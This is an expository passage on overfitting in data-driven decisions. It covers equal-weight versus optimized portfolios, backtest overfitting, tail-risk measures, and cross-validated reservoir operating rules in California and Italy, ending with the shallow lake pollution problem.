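DeMiguel and colleagues used seven datasets of monthly returns to compare 14 portfolio models with the 1/N rule, which divides money equally among N assets. The rule does not use past returns, so it cannot overfit them. In the main tests, they computed each model's weights from the previous 120 months, recorded the return in the following month, and moved the window forward by one month.

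The 2006 draft gives these monthly Sharpe ratios for plain mean-variance optimization. The in-sample column uses weights fitted to the whole dataset at once.

| Dataset | Optimized, in-sample | Optimized, out-of-sample | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sectors of the S&P 500 | 0.385 | 0.079 | 0.188 |
| International stock indexes | 0.209 | −0.072 | 0.128 |
| US stock portfolios sorted by size and book value, plus four factor portfolios | 0.536 | −0.003 | 0.175 |

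In the dataset of industries, the monthly weights ranged from about −3.8 million percent to 970,000 percent. Weights this extreme can arise when the unscaled weights add up to nearly zero and the rescaling divides by a tiny number. Nobody could hold such a portfolio, so beating plain optimization is weak evidence for equal weights. A comparison with models designed to cope with estimation error is more informative. *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification* (2009), the published version, reports that none of the 14 models was consistently better than equal weights in Sharpe ratio, trading volume or certainty-equivalent return, the safe return that an investor would accept instead of the portfolio.

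The study also estimates how much data plain optimization would need. If the covariances are known and only the average returns need estimating, it beats equal weights on average when

number of months > N / (S² − E²),

where S is the best possible monthly Sharpe ratio and E is the ratio for equal weights. The difference S² − E² measures what there is to gain from the right weights, and N divided by the number of months measures the cost of estimation error. For values typical of the US stock market, S = 0.15 and E = 0.12, 25 assets require about 3,090 months. Estimating the covariances as well adds to this, but errors in the average returns do most of the damage. The published figures are around 3,000 months for 25 assets and 6,000 for 50, or 250 and 500 years.

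These figures depend heavily on how well equal weights perform. With S = 0.40 and E = 0.20, the formula gives only 208 months for 25 assets. In one of the simulated markets in the 2006 draft, equal weights on 25 assets achieved 98 percent of the best possible Sharpe ratio, and plain optimization still had not matched them when it used 6,000 months of data, partly because there was so little left to gain.

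### Constraints, shrinkage and other replies

The simplest fix is to forbid short sales. In the two-asset example, the investor would then put everything into the first asset and get a Sharpe ratio of 0.400, against 0.401 for equal weights. The loss almost disappears, although the estimate is as wrong as before. DeMiguel and colleagues explain that the ban works like a correction to the estimates. Here it has the same effect as raising the second asset's estimated return from 8 to 8.91 percent, the point at which the optimizer stops shorting it.

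Shrinkage, which pulls each estimate toward a common value as in the Bayesian correction, helped less in their tests. One standard version moved the estimated returns between 31 and 66 percent of the way to the common value, but its Sharpe ratios were only slightly better than those of plain optimization. Ignoring the estimated returns worked better. A model that minimized variance without short sales had a higher Sharpe ratio than equal weights in four of the six datasets reported in the draft, though most of the differences were too small to distinguish from chance. Distributionally robust optimization can also beat plain sample averaging, but Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2021), in *A Data-Driven Approach to Beating SAA Out-of-Sample*, note that this is not guaranteed.

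Yuan and Zhou (2023), in *Why Naive 1/N Diversification Is Not So Naive*, explain the result theoretically. When both the number of assets N and the number of months T are large, the true Sharpe ratio of the plain optimized portfolio is approximately

S × √[(1 − N/T) / (1 + (N/T)/S²)].

With 25 assets, 120 months of data and an S of 0.144, close to the ratio for the S&P 500, the optimized portfolio gets about 27 percent of the best possible Sharpe ratio. If equal weights get 85 percent, the optimizer needs 3,205 months of data to match them, which is close to the earlier estimate. Yuan and Zhou also prove that equal weights approach the best possible portfolio as assets are added, if a single common factor drives returns and the remaining risks cancel out.

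Yuan and Zhou found that combining an equally weighted portfolio with an estimated one does better than equal weights alone when there are few assets relative to the months of data. With many assets, they improved on equal weights by adding portfolios based on known pricing anomalies or on machine-learning forecasts. That gain depends on the added portfolios staying profitable, which they say can't be guaranteed in theory.

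An article in Benefits Canada, a trade publication on pensions, defends optimization on the grounds that equal weighting ignores essential investment knowledge. This objection is fair when investors know something that doesn't depend on the sample, such as that short-term government debt is less volatile than shares. It is weaker for 25 similar stock portfolios, because most of the information that distinguishes them comes from the same 120 months. Later studies have kept equal weights as the benchmark. Gelmini and Uberti (2024) replicated the 2009 study and titled their article *The Equally Weighted Portfolio Still Remains a Challenging Benchmark*. The choice of datasets can also favor one side, so Li used many datasets instead of a few to compare equal weights with 13 rules that supposedly beat them.

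### Backtest overfitting

A backtest simulates how a trading strategy would have performed on past prices. A researcher who runs many backtests and keeps the best is choosing from a list of candidates, as in the optimizer's curse. In *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014) calculated how good the best backtest should look when every strategy is worthless.

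With y years of data, the estimated annual Sharpe ratio of a worthless strategy varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√y. If the researcher tries N independent strategies, then

expected best Sharpe ratio ≈ M(N) / √y,

where M(N) is the expected highest of N draws from a standard normal distribution. Solving for y gives the minimum backtest length, the number of years at which the best worthless strategy is expected to reach a chosen Sharpe ratio R and no more:

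y ≈ (M(N) / R)² < 2 ln(N) / R².

An annual Sharpe ratio of 1 would attract many investors. With two years of data, a researcher can expect the best of 7 worthless strategies to reach it. With five years, it takes 45 strategies, and with ten years roughly 700. The simpler bound on the right is conservative, since it gives a minimum of 7.6 years for 45 strategies instead of five. A backtest longer than the minimum can still be overfitted, because the formula describes an average and some searches find a higher Sharpe ratio by luck.

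Bailey and colleagues also searched for a monthly trading rule in 1,000 daily prices generated as a random walk, so no rule could have real value. They tried 8,800 combinations of entry day, holding period, the loss at which to sell, and whether to buy or short. The best had a Sharpe ratio of 1.27. The chance that its true ratio was below zero was under 1 percent according to a standard test that ignored the search. The formula would predict a best ratio of about 1.9 for 8,800 independent strategies, but many of these combinations trade on nearly the same days, so there were fewer independent chances of a high ratio by luck.

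Investors cannot judge a winning backtest unless the researcher also reports the number of trials, which lets them discount the result. Harvey (2013) proposes a method for calculating this discount, or "haircut", on a reported Sharpe ratio, and a minimum profit that a strategy should reach before investors take it seriously.

Bailey and colleagues show that a worthless strategy selected on past returns can do worse afterward than the roughly zero return one would expect. If every candidate's gains and losses must add up to the same total over the whole period, the candidate with the best first half has the worst second half. They found a similar reversal in simulations where cumulative profits drifted back toward a long-run level. The reversal depends on losses tending to follow gains. If profits came in long runs instead, the best candidate from the first half could keep doing well for a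 while.

Wiecki, Campbell and colleagues (2016), in *All that Glitters Is Not Gold*, compared backtests with out-of-sample performance for 888 trading algorithms from Quantopian, an online platform for developing them, and described a tendency for backtested strategies to overfit the past. Alpha Architect's *Quantifying Backtest Overfitting in Alternative Beta Strategies* summarizes a study of 215 strategies that global investment banks developed and promoted. The median fall in Sharpe ratio between the backtest and the live period was 73 percent. Overfitting is probably not the only cause, because a real opportunity can also shrink when other investors copy the strategy or market conditions change.

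### Minimizing losses in the worst scenarios

Some investors care less about the average return than about rare, large losses. They may minimize conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), the average loss in a chosen share of the worst cases. If that share is 1 percent and the search ensemble has 1,000 scenarios, the score is the average of ten losses. The other 990 scenarios affect the score only if a change in the portfolio weights moves them into the worst ten. An average of ten losses also has about ten times the sampling error of an average of 1,000 losses with the same spread.

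CVaR depends only on the worst scenarios, so the optimizer has few outcomes to fit. If 1,000 assets each have an even, independent chance of rising in any crash, about one will have risen in all ten of the worst scenarios, since the chance for each is 1 in 1,024. The optimizer will buy that asset as if it were insurance, but in the next crash it is as likely to fall as to rise. Real assets tend to fall together in a crash, so such a record is rarer, but the optimizer can also blend many assets to offset the particular losses in the ensemble. As it reduces those losses, other scenarios become the worst ones, and it adjusts the weights to them too. The final CVaR therefore tends to understate the real tail risk, especially when there are few scenarios and many adjustable weights.

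Investors can reduce this problem by minimizing a risk measure that is easier to estimate. The average of the worst 10 percent uses 100 of the 1,000 scenarios, and variance uses all of them. Neither is exactly what the investor wants to control. But if portfolios that do well on either measure also tend to have small extreme losses, minimizing that measure may leave less real tail risk than minimizing the 1 percent figure directly.

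Learning from a sample adds another kind of tail risk even when no search has exploited the worst scenarios. *How Risky Is Your Data-Driven Policy?* (Besbes and Rieger, 2026) studies organizations that use the same procedure repeatedly, each time with new data. For example, a retailer that bases its order on a slow year's sales may run out of stock in an ordinary week.

Suppose action A always loses 10, while action B loses 20 in one case out of twenty and nothing otherwise. The average loss over the worst tenth of cases is 10 for both, so they are equally good by that measure. If the data lead to choosing A half the time and B half the time, the pooled results contain losses of 20 in 2.5 percent of cases and losses of 10 in half of them. The worst tenth now averages 12.5. Besbes and Rieger call the extra 2.5 the sample-risk premium, and it arises even though every chosen action was optimal.

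In their numerical examples, this premium made up about 74 to 97 percent of the tail risk beyond that of a planner who knows the true distribution. They distinguish it from the optimizer's curse because it is measured from true risks, not inflated estimates. It matters most to an organization that pools losses over many separately trained decisions. Someone judging one chosen portfolio still needs fresh scenarios to find out how far its CVaR is understated.

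### Neural networks trained on simulated markets

An investor with a model of the market can generate as many scenarios as the computer allows, so even very flexible plans may generalize well. Chen and Dang (2026), in *Convergence of Neural Network Policies for Risk–Reward Optimization*, tested this on drawing down a pension. A retiree decides at fixed times how much to withdraw and how to divide the remaining money among assets. One neural network sets the withdrawal and another sets the division.

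Chen and Dang compared the trained policies with a reference solution they computed on a grid, using a method that provably converges to the optimum. The withdrawals and allocations agreed closely with the reference. The agreement also held on a large independent set of scenarios, so it was not just a result of overfitting to the training paths. Chen and Dang also prove that the best result on the training paths approaches the true optimum as the networks and the number of paths grow, under conditions that include wealth staying within fixed limits.

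The policies' limited inputs and outputs help to explain the good result. Each network has many adjustable numbers but receives only the date and the retiree's current wealth. Every path starts with the same wealth, so the first decision must be the same for all of them. Later, many paths pass through similar levels of wealth, so a decision that suits one must also work for the others. Individual paths are therefore much harder to memorize than scenarios in the reservoir table, where the first week's flow identifies the whole scenario. The networks must also keep withdrawals within set bounds, and they cannot sell assets short, so they cannot produce the extreme weights of plain mean-variance optimization.

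The grid solution is optimal only for an assumed model of market returns. The modeler must choose the model's average returns and volatilities, usually from a limited historical record. A mistake in these values is a simulator error, and generating more paths from the same model will not reveal it.

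## Reservoir rules trained on California floods and droughts

A dam may go decades without a flood that seriously tests its operating rules. Flow records therefore contain few of the events that matter most, and a search can easily overfit a rule to those few. Researchers in California and Italy have tested for this by tuning release rules on some years or climate projections and then running them on others.

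Operators of California's reservoirs want them full in spring, so that farms and cities have water through the dry summer, but need empty space in winter to catch floods. The California Department of Water Resources must draw its reservoirs down in the wetter months to keep enough of this space, known as the flood pool, according to its *Report Shows Forecast Informed Reservoir Operations Can Increase Region Resilience*. The flood pool requirements are in each reservoir's water control manual, which the US Army Corps of Engineers oversees.

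Current manuals generally set the size of the flood pool by date, using the timing and size of past floods. An operator may therefore have to release water in January when no storm is coming, and then run short in August. Forecast-informed operation would keep the lake higher in dry weather and lower it before a storm. The Corps has allowed some use of forecasts since 2016. Under the regulation, forecasts can inform planning, but releases should still follow the manual's plan "based on observed conditions" as far as practicable (quoted in Talbot and Yeates, *Forecast Informed Reservoir Operations*, 2026). According to the California Department of Water Resources, the next step is to add forecast-informed operation to the manuals when agencies update them.

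### How a search tunes a release rule

In policy search, an engineer chooses the form of a release rule and leaves some of its numbers open. A simulator runs the rule through a record of river flows, usually one day at a time, using the water balance

storage today = storage yesterday + inflow − release.

The simulator then computes a score for the whole record. A search algorithm changes the open numbers, simulates the record again and keeps the versions that score best. The flow record is the search ensemble, and each year in it serves roughly as one scenario.

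Many forecast-informed rules use a risk tolerance curve. Forecasters issue an ensemble of perhaps 40 inflow forecasts for the next two weeks. For each day ahead, the operator calculates the share of forecasts in which the lake would rise above its seasonal storage limit if the dam released nothing. If that share is higher than the curve allows, the operator releases just enough water to lower the share to the allowed level.

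CWEMF (2025), a California forum for water modelers, published an example for the Exchequer reservoir. Its curve allows a 3 percent risk of the lake exceeding its limit one day ahead, 10 percent at two days, 20 at three, 30 at four, 40 at five and 50 at six or seven. The allowed risk rises because distant forecasts are less certain and the operator will still have time to react. If 15 of 40 forecasts (37.5 percent) show the lake over its limit in four days, the operator releases enough water to reduce the number to 12 (30 percent).

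### Fourteen reservoirs and ten years of forecasts

Taylor, Brodeur and colleagues (2024), in *Variability, Attributes, and Drivers of Optimal Forecast-Informed Reservoir Operating Policies*, tuned rules of this kind for 14 reservoirs in California's Central Valley, using archived forecasts from November 2013 to May 2023. An earlier study of Lake Mendocino, north of San Francisco, had used 14 separate numbers for the risk curve, one for each day ahead. Taylor and colleagues replaced them with a straight line, partly to reduce overfitting.

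Each reservoir's rule has three parameters. One is the number of days ahead for which the rule tolerates no risk at all, and another is how fast the tolerance rises after that. The remaining parameter multiplies the seasonal storage limit, so a higher value leaves a smaller flood pool. The search maximized

sum over reservoirs of (average storage / capacity − number of days with a release above the safe maximum).

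The safe maximum depends mainly on how much water the downstream levees can carry. A single day above it counts as much in this score as a full reservoir of stored water, so the search effectively rejects any rule that exceeds the maximum on the training record. The search algorithm evaluated about 30,000 candidate rules from each of ten random starting points.

On the full record, the best rules raised average storage by 8.1 percent of capacity, or about 1.1 million acre-feet (1.35 cubic kilometers) across the system, without any release above the safe maximum. Most of this gain came from the higher storage limit. A comparison rule that raised the limit but ignored the forecasts stored about as much water, but had to release at the safe maximum more often. The forecasts mainly let operators spread releases over several days before a flood.

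The record was also fairly dry. The largest inflow at Oroville, in February 2017, would be expected about once in 33 years. If the climate stayed the same, a rule used for 50 years would have almost an 80 percent chance of meeting a larger inflow. Keeping flood space empty does little to improve a rule's results over such a dry decade, so a search is unlikely to favor it.

The training record also left the choice of rule partly open. All ten optimization runs, begun from random starts, scored within 1 percent of the best but reached different parameters. Some rules combined a high storage limit with cautious releases, and others a lower limit with more tolerance for risk. These rules could behave differently in a new flood despite their similar scores. Taylor and colleagues expect operating agencies to prefer the lower limit because it changes existing practice less.

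### Leaving out one year at a time

To test the rules on new floods, Taylor and colleagues used leave-one-year-out cross-validation. They tuned the rules on nine of the ten years, tested them on the remaining year, and repeated this until each year had been the test year once. This makes good use of scarce data, because each year contributes to nine searches and one test.

Average storage changed little, differing from the fully trained result by less than 2 percent at 13 reservoirs and by 5.7 percent at Pine Flat. Flood safety was worse. Releases exceeded the safe maximum on 20 days in total: 7 at Pardee and 12 at Pine Flat, both with 2017 left out, and 1 at Exchequer with 2023 left out. The other 11 reservoirs had none.

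Storage generalized better because it is an average over thousands of days, while the flood results depend on only a few. When failures are counted by reservoir and year, the rules failed in three of the 140 combinations tested, or about 2 percent, which is a good result for so little data. For a convex problem with three variables and nine training scenarios, the bound given earlier allows an expected failure rate of up to 30 percent, though it does not strictly apply to these rules.

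On the score used in the search, the tuned rules did far worse than the existing ones. Across 14 reservoirs, a storage gain of 8.1 percent adds about 1.1 points, while 20 days of releases above the safe maximum subtract 20 points. The existing rules had no such days. The penalty is deliberately severe and does not estimate flood damage, which would depend on how far each release exceeded the limit and who lives downstream.

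The test was also not fully independent of the years it left out. Taylor and colleagues took the limits on how fast releases can change from the largest daily changes in the observed record. Where an observed release had exceeded the published safe maximum, they used the observed value instead. The simulator could therefore contain information from the test year, even though the search did not use that year.

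### Why two storms broke the rules

All the failures happened when several floods arrived close together. At Pardee in 2017, a major flood arrived in mid-February and another late in the month. The reservoir had to make room for the second flood soon after the first, and the rule released more water than the safe maximum.

An example shows why a search without such a year would choose too small a flood pool. Suppose a storm brings 120 units of water in three days and the dam can safely release 10 units a day. The dam releases 30 units during the storm, so the lake needs 90 units of empty space. A search on years when such storms come one at a time would find that 90 units are enough.

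Suppose an identical storm begins four days after the first one ends. With no other inflow, the dam can release 40 units in between, but the second storm needs 90 units of space. The operator is 50 units short and has to exceed the safe release rate or let the lake spill. To handle both storms, the lake would have needed 140 units of space at the start. Forecasting the second storm after the first has begun doesn't help much, because the dam is already releasing as much as it safely can.

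Pardee and Exchequer were especially exposed because their largest inflows are high relative to their safe release rates. With 2017 in the training record, the search found rules for Pardee and Pine Flat that stayed within the limit. In many problems, only a few scenarios determine the chosen plan, and 2017 was one of them for these two reservoirs.

### A limit based on the older flow record

Taylor and colleagues had forecasts for only ten years, but they had daily flows back to 1994. They used the older flows to limit how far the search could raise the storage limit. For each reservoir, they divided the largest three-day inflow in the training years by the largest in 1994–2013, and scaled the highest permitted multiplier by this ratio. A ratio of three-quarters, for example, would reduce the highest permitted multiplier by a quarter.

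When they repeated the leave-one-year-out test with this cap, no reservoir exceeded its safe maximum. Average storage fell by about 4 percent. Even if that were 4 percent of capacity, about half of the original gain would remain. The cap required no forecasts for the older years. It restricts the parameter that the search had pushed too far, while the rest of the rule can still adapt to forecasts.

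The result is somewhat weaker evidence than a first test would be, because Taylor and colleagues added the cap after seeing the failures and checked it on the same ten years. The cap also depends on the largest inflow in a 20-year period, which could be unusually small. Taylor and colleagues still recommend some limit on the size of the flood pool, especially at reservoirs with low safe release rates.

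### Choosing training scenarios by baseline regret

If one winter can determine a rule, the choice of training scenarios may matter more than their number. Cohen, Zeff and Herman (2021) tested this in *How do the properties of training scenarios influence the robustness of reservoir operating policies*, using a model of Shasta, Oroville and Folsom, three large reservoirs in northern California. They used 97 projections of flow and snowpack derived from 31 global climate models under various levels of greenhouse gas emissions, and scored the rules on the years 2070 to 2100.

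The rules that Cohen and colleagues trained have 34 decision variables. These control how cautiously operators forecast inflow from the snowpack, how far they may cut deliveries to save water for the next year, and when they start refilling after the flood season. Most of the settings differ between five types of year, from wet to critically dry. Each variable can take 60 values, so specifying one set of rules takes about 200 bits. For a pass-or-fail test with a 5 percent failure rate, the bound based on counting plans would require around 2,800 scenarios, but the rules were trained on at most 50.

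The study described each scenario by its average flow, its snowpack and its baseline regret, which is how much worse the existing rule does in that scenario than the best rule a search could find if it knew the scenario in advance. Suppose the existing rule scores 40 in one scenario and the best rule scores 70. The baseline regret is then 30. In a drought so severe that the existing rule scores 20 and the best possible rule scores 21, the regret is only 1. A search can learn little from that drought, despite its severity, because no rule does much better than the existing one.

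The real calculation is more complicated because Cohen and colleagues scored rules on five objectives: flood control, water left in storage at the end of the year, flow out of the Sacramento–San Joaquin Delta, water exports from the Delta, and hydropower. A search therefore returns a set of rules with different trade-offs. For each scenario, they measured the five-dimensional volume between the existing rule's results and those of the best set. This volume is the baseline regret. When they tested a set of trained rules on a new scenario, they measured the volume between the existing rule's results and the trained rules' results, then divided it by the baseline regret for that scenario. A value of 1 means the trained rules did as well as rules designed with perfect knowledge of the scenario.

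A clustering algorithm sorted the scenarios into a high-regret group and two low-regret groups, one wet and one dry. Cohen and colleagues randomly split each group, for a total of 50 training scenarios and 47 test scenarios. They then compared rules trained on different combinations of the groups.

| Test scenarios | Training sets that did best |
|---|---|
| High-regret (12) | The 13 high-regret scenarios, and all 50 |
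| Low-regret wet (16) | High-regret and low-regret wet together (30) |
| Low-regret dry (19) | High-regret and low-regret dry together (33) |
| All (47) | No single winner; the 13 high-regret scenarios and all 50 both beat the low-regret sets |

Rules trained on 13 high-regret scenarios performed no worse on the full test set than rules trained on all 50. They also outperformed rules trained on the 37 low-regret scenarios, which covered a similar range of wet and dry conditions. Training on the 13 took 6,500 hours of computing time, plus 3,233 hours to find the best rules for all 97 scenarios, which is necessary to calculate baseline regret. Training on all 50 took 24,500 hours.

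The saved time could go toward a longer search, or the unused scenarios could go into the test ensemble. But "no worse" means only that a statistical test on 47 scenarios found no significant difference, and the test could have missed a modest one. The high-regret group also contained unusually varied scenarios, which may explain part of its success. Low-regret scenarios still had some value, since adding wet ones to the high-regret group improved the rules for wet futures, though adding dry ones made them worse.

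The test scores are probably too favorable. Before comparing the training sets, Cohen and colleagues removed any rule that failed to beat the existing rule in every test scenario. A planner could not do this, because the filter uses the test scenarios to choose among the trained rules. They applied the same filter to every training set, so it affects the comparison between sets less than the absolute scores.

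Cohen and colleagues also acknowledge that the climate scenarios may be related. One climate model can supply several scenarios under different emissions, and different models can share components. A random split can put similar scenarios in both the training and test sets, so a rule may do well in the test partly because it was trained on a similar future. Keeping all the scenarios from one model in the same set would make the test stricter, though scenarios from different models could still be related.

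There is a physical reason to expect some of the rules to work outside the training set. Snow normally stores winter water until late spring, but the snowpack shrinks in all 97 scenarios. The trained rules compensate by holding back more water early in the irrigation season and refilling the reservoirs earlier. These changes help whenever the snow melts early, so they depend less on the exact sequence of floods and droughts than a rule tuned to two particular storms would.

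### Cross-validation, bagging and early stopping

Planners can also change how the search uses its scenarios. *Bootstrap Aggregation and Cross-Validation Methods to Reduce Overfitting in Reservoir Control Policy Search* (Brodeur, Herman and Steinschneider, 2020) applied two machine learning methods to Folsom. Each release rule was a binary tree, a branching series of yes-or-no questions about current conditions, such as whether the lake is above a certain level, that leads to an instruction. Trees are easy for operators to read, but each extra question gives the search another threshold to fit to a particular flood or drought.

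The researchers produced new flow sequences by resampling, guided by a reconstruction of inflows from before modern measurements. In cross-validation, the search uses some of the sequences to propose rules, and the planner chooses among those rules by their scores on other sequences.

Bagging, short for bootstrap aggregation, runs a separate search on each of many resampled sequences and combines the resulting rules, for instance by averaging their releases or taking a vote between their instructions. In ordinary bagging, each sample draws years at random with replacement, so a given year appears in about 63 percent of the samples and two given years appear together in about 40 percent. Most of the rules will therefore lack a threshold that helps only when two particular droughts are both in the record, and combining the rules will weaken its effect while preserving responses that help in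 nearly every sequence.

Brodeur and colleagues found that cross-validation together with certain ways of combining rules could improve out-of-sample results for both water supply and flood risk. They held the total amount of computation fixed, so the improvement did not come from a longer search. This matters for bagging, which must divide that computation among many searches. Neither method can prepare a rule for an event that none of the sequences contains. Resampling that only reorders observed flows may place two storms closer together, but it cannot produce a daily flow higher than the highest in the record.

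In their study of Lake Como in Italy, *Opportunities and challenges of Ensemble Forecast and Cross-Validation for MOEA optimisation*, Spinelli, Giuliani and Castelletti (2024) observed overfitting while the search was still running. They developed an early stopping rule, which ends the search before it fits the training data too closely. In the usual form of early stopping, the best score on the training years keeps rising as the search continues, while the score on held-out years rises at first, levels off and may then fall. The planner stops near the peak of the held-out score. Spinelli and colleagues report that their rule saves computing time and still produces robust plans.

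They tested the plans with blocked cross-validation, which holds out whole stretches of consecutive data. If they had held out scattered days, almost every test day would have had a training day next to it with a similar lake level and weather. Blocks reduce this overlap, but the final score still has to come from a block that was not used to decide when to stop the search.

### Synthetic forecasts as test scenarios

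Forecast-informed rules can overfit to forecast errors as well as to floods. If the forecasts for the worst storm in the record happened to be accurate five days ahead, a search may select a rule that waits until five days before a storm to act. The next storm may be just as large but harder to predict. To study past storms, forecasters produce hindcasts, the forecasts a current system would have issued on past dates. Brodeur, Taylor and colleagues (2025) note in *Synthetic Ensemble Forecasts* that hindcasts typically provide a single sequence covering 30 to 40 years. Each historical flood therefore has only one set of forecasts.

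For a given 15-day stretch of river flow, their method finds the 30 most similar stretches in the hindcast period and picks one at random. It then takes the ensemble forecast for that stretch and multiplies each day's values by the ratio of the given flow to the matching flow. Suppose the flow on the fifth day is 60 units, the matching flow was 40, and one of the forecasts for it was 36. The synthetic forecast is then 54, which is 10 percent too low, as the original forecast was. Repeating the random choice gives many plausible forecasts for the same flood, including floods from years without hindcasts.

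The method limits the scaling when flows are close to zero, because dividing by a tiny flow would produce absurd forecasts. It also limits the scaling at longer lead times, where scaling would otherwise make the forecasts too accurate. Brodeur and colleagues checked whether relative forecast errors change with the size of a flood and found no evidence of this in the hindcasts. The assumption that relative errors don't change remains untested for floods larger than any in the hindcast period.

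They also tested the forecasts by simulating the same reservoir release rule with the real hindcast and with many synthetic ones, then comparing the resulting lake levels and releases. If the method works, the results from the real hindcast should look like one more random draw from the synthetic results. The new method consistently did better on this test than an older one across simplified reservoirs based on five California sites. CW3E, a weather and water research center at the University of California San Diego, considers such methods mature enough for use in updates to water control manuals. One of the developers, Brodeur, is affiliated with the center, so its assessment is not independent.

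### Enlarged floods at Oroville

CW3E's *Comparing the Robustness of Forecast-Informed Reservoir Operating Policies under Forecast Uncertainty* (2026) summarizes a study that tested three kinds of rule at Lake Oroville, using the real hindcast and 100 synthetic ones. The researchers enlarged the floods of 1986, 1997, 2006 and 2017 to sizes expected once in 100, 200 or 300 years, and calculated how large a flood pool each rule would need to handle them safely.

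Ensemble forecast operations is the risk-curve method described above. Model predictive control calculates a new release schedule each day instead of following a fixed curve. It chooses the schedule that minimizes penalties for coming close to a spill and for drawing the lake too low. The simplest method adds up the forecast inflow over the next one to five days, takes the 70th percentile of the ensemble, and releases water according to a chart.

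Model predictive control did well with the real hindcast, but its results varied much more across the synthetic forecasts than those of the other methods. A test on the real hindcast alone would have shown one favorable result from a wide range. The simplest method was less sensitive to forecast errors but needed a larger flood pool, partly because it doesn't use forecasts beyond five days. Even so, for floods smaller than the 300-year flood, nearly all the rules needed a much smaller flood pool than Oroville has now.

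The researchers also tuned versions of the risk curve on all the hindcasts, on hindcasts with particular extreme events left out, and on synthetic forecasts. The versions tuned on synthetic forecasts, which the researchers tested on other synthetic forecasts, were the most robust to forecast errors. Taylor and three co-authors suggest that training on synthetic forecasts helps to avoid overfitting to a single forecast ensemble.

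Leaving the largest historical flood out of training did not make the risk-curve rules worse, as long as the weight that sets aversion to flood risk in the score was low enough. According to CW3E, lower weights correspond to greater aversion, and in many cases the choice of weight affected performance more than the type of rule did. Putting more emphasis on flood risk in the score can therefore partly make up for a missing flood, because it keeps the search from cutting the flood pool to the minimum needed for the training floods.

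This favorable result agrees with the 2024 study, in which Oroville was one of the 11 reservoirs that passed the leave-one-year-out test. The rules for Pardee, Exchequer and Pine Flat failed when a flood year was left out of training, and success at Oroville is weak evidence about them. Enlarging a historical flood keeps its original timing, so the Oroville tests contain bigger storms but few new sequences of storms, and a sequence of storms caused the earlier failures.

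## The shallow lake problem and searches over many scenarios

The reservoir studies relied on a limited number of recorded floods and climate projections. Researchers who compare ways of searching over scenarios often use a much simpler system, for which they can generate as many scenarios as they like. In the shallow lake problem, which Carpenter, Ludwig and Brock introduced in 1999, a town decides how much phosphorus to release into a lake each year. The phosphorus comes from farming and industry, which bring economic benefits. But if too much of it builds up, the lake tips into a polluted state and does not recover on its own.

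### How the lake tips

The phosphorus level changes from year to year according to

next level = X + a + Y − bX + X^q / (1 + X^q).

Here X is the current level, a is the town's release and Y is the random natural inflow. The lake loses a share b of its phosphorus each year through outflow. The last term is phosphorus that returns from the sediment, and q controls how steeply this recycling rises with the level. Below a critical level, the loss exceeds the recycling and the lake can recover. Just above it, recycling exceeds the loss and pollution keeps growing even without any inflow.

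Five quantities are uncertain. Bartholomew and Kwakkel (2020), in *On considering robustness in the search phase of Robust Decision Making*, give the usual ranges and reference values:

| Parameter | Range | Reference value |
|---|---|---|
| b, share lost each year | 0.1–0.45 | 0.42 |
| q, steepness of recycling | 2–4.5 | 2 |
| Mean natural inflow | 0.01–0.05 | 0.02 |
| Standard deviation of natural inflow | 0.001–0.005 | 0.0017 |
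| Discount factor for future benefits | 0.93–0.99 | 0.98 |

In this problem, a scenario is one set of values for these five parameters. Researchers simulate each scenario with many random sequences of natural inflow and average the results.

Suppose the lake starts clean, the town releases 0.02 every year, and the natural inflow is always 0.02. After one year the level is 0.04. With b = 0.42 and q = 2, the lake keeps 58 percent of that (0.0232), recycling adds 0.0016 and the new inflows add 0.04, so the level after two years is 0.065. With b = 0.30 the lake keeps 70 percent, so the level is 0.070, and the difference builds up over time.

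| Year | Level with b = 0.42 | Level with b = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| 2 | 0.065 | 0.070 |
| 5 | 0.103 | 0.133 |
| 10 | 0.127 | 0.220 |
| 15 | 0.136 | 0.356 |
| 20 | 0.140 | 0.779 |
| Critical level | 0.545 | 0.333 |

The first lake settles at about 0.143. The second passes its critical level in year 15 and ends up above 3. By year 10 the town can no longer save the second lake by stopping all releases, because the natural inflow alone would push it past that level. The first lake could absorb a constant release of about 0.026 a year indefinitely, and the second only about 0.003. A search that rewards releases and is run only on the first lake will tend to choose releases close to 0.026.

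Researchers usually score plans on four objectives: a low peak level of pollution; high reliability, the share of years in which pollution stays below the lake's critical level; high utility, the discounted benefit of the releases; and high inertia, the share of years without a large change in the release. These objectives conflict, so a search returns a Pareto set instead of a single best plan. A plan belongs to this set if no other plan is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one.

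### Three search designs

Many-objective robust decision making, which Kasprzyk and colleagues proposed in 2013, adds an automated search to robust decision making. The analyst specifies the model, the possible decisions, the objectives and the uncertain parameters. An evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the best plans found so far, then searches for the Pareto set in a single reference scenario. The analyst re-evaluates every plan in the set by simulating it across a large ensemble, then looks for weaknesses and revises, as in ordinary robust decision making. The large ensemble affects which plans the analyst keeps, but it is not used in the algorithm's search.

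The multi-scenario version repeats the search in several other scenarios, usually ones where the first plans did badly, and pools the resulting plans. Each plan is still optimized for one scenario, but the pool contains plans suited to different futures.

Many-objective robust optimization simulates every candidate plan in each scenario of a search ensemble. For each objective, the analyst reduces the results to a robustness score, such as the share of scenarios in which the plan meets a target, and the algorithm optimizes these scores. An ensemble of 50 scenarios requires 50 times as much simulation per candidate as a single scenario would.

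### One, five or fifty search scenarios

Bartholomew and Kwakkel compared the three designs on three kinds of plan. A static plan fixes every year's release in advance. A yearly rule sets each release according to the current pollution level. A ten-year rule works the same way, but the town can change the release only once a decade.

The single-scenario search used the reference values. The multi-scenario search added four difficult scenarios for each kind of plan. The robust optimization used 50 scenarios drawn by Latin hypercube sampling, which spreads the draws evenly over each parameter's range. All the plans were then re-evaluated on the same 10,000 scenarios to measure the share in which each plan met four targets: peak pollution below the critical level, reliability of at least 0.8, utility of at least 0.75 and inertia of at least 0.99.

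The table shows two measures of success. The first, hypervolume, is the size of the region that a set of plans covers in the four robustness scores, so a larger value means better or more varied trade-offs. The second measure is the number of plans that stayed in the Pareto set after the researchers pooled the plans from all three designs.

| Search design | Static plan | Ten-year rule | Yearly rule |
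|---|---|---|---|
| One scenario | 0.044; 1 of 90 | 0.010; 2 of 48 | 0.153; 6 of 110 |
| Five separate scenarios | 0.064; 25 of 291 | 0.142; 26 of 113 | 0.216; 58 of 209 |
| Robustness over 50 scenarios | 0.058; 7 of 7 | 0.122; 6 of 6 | 0.190; 22 of 22 |

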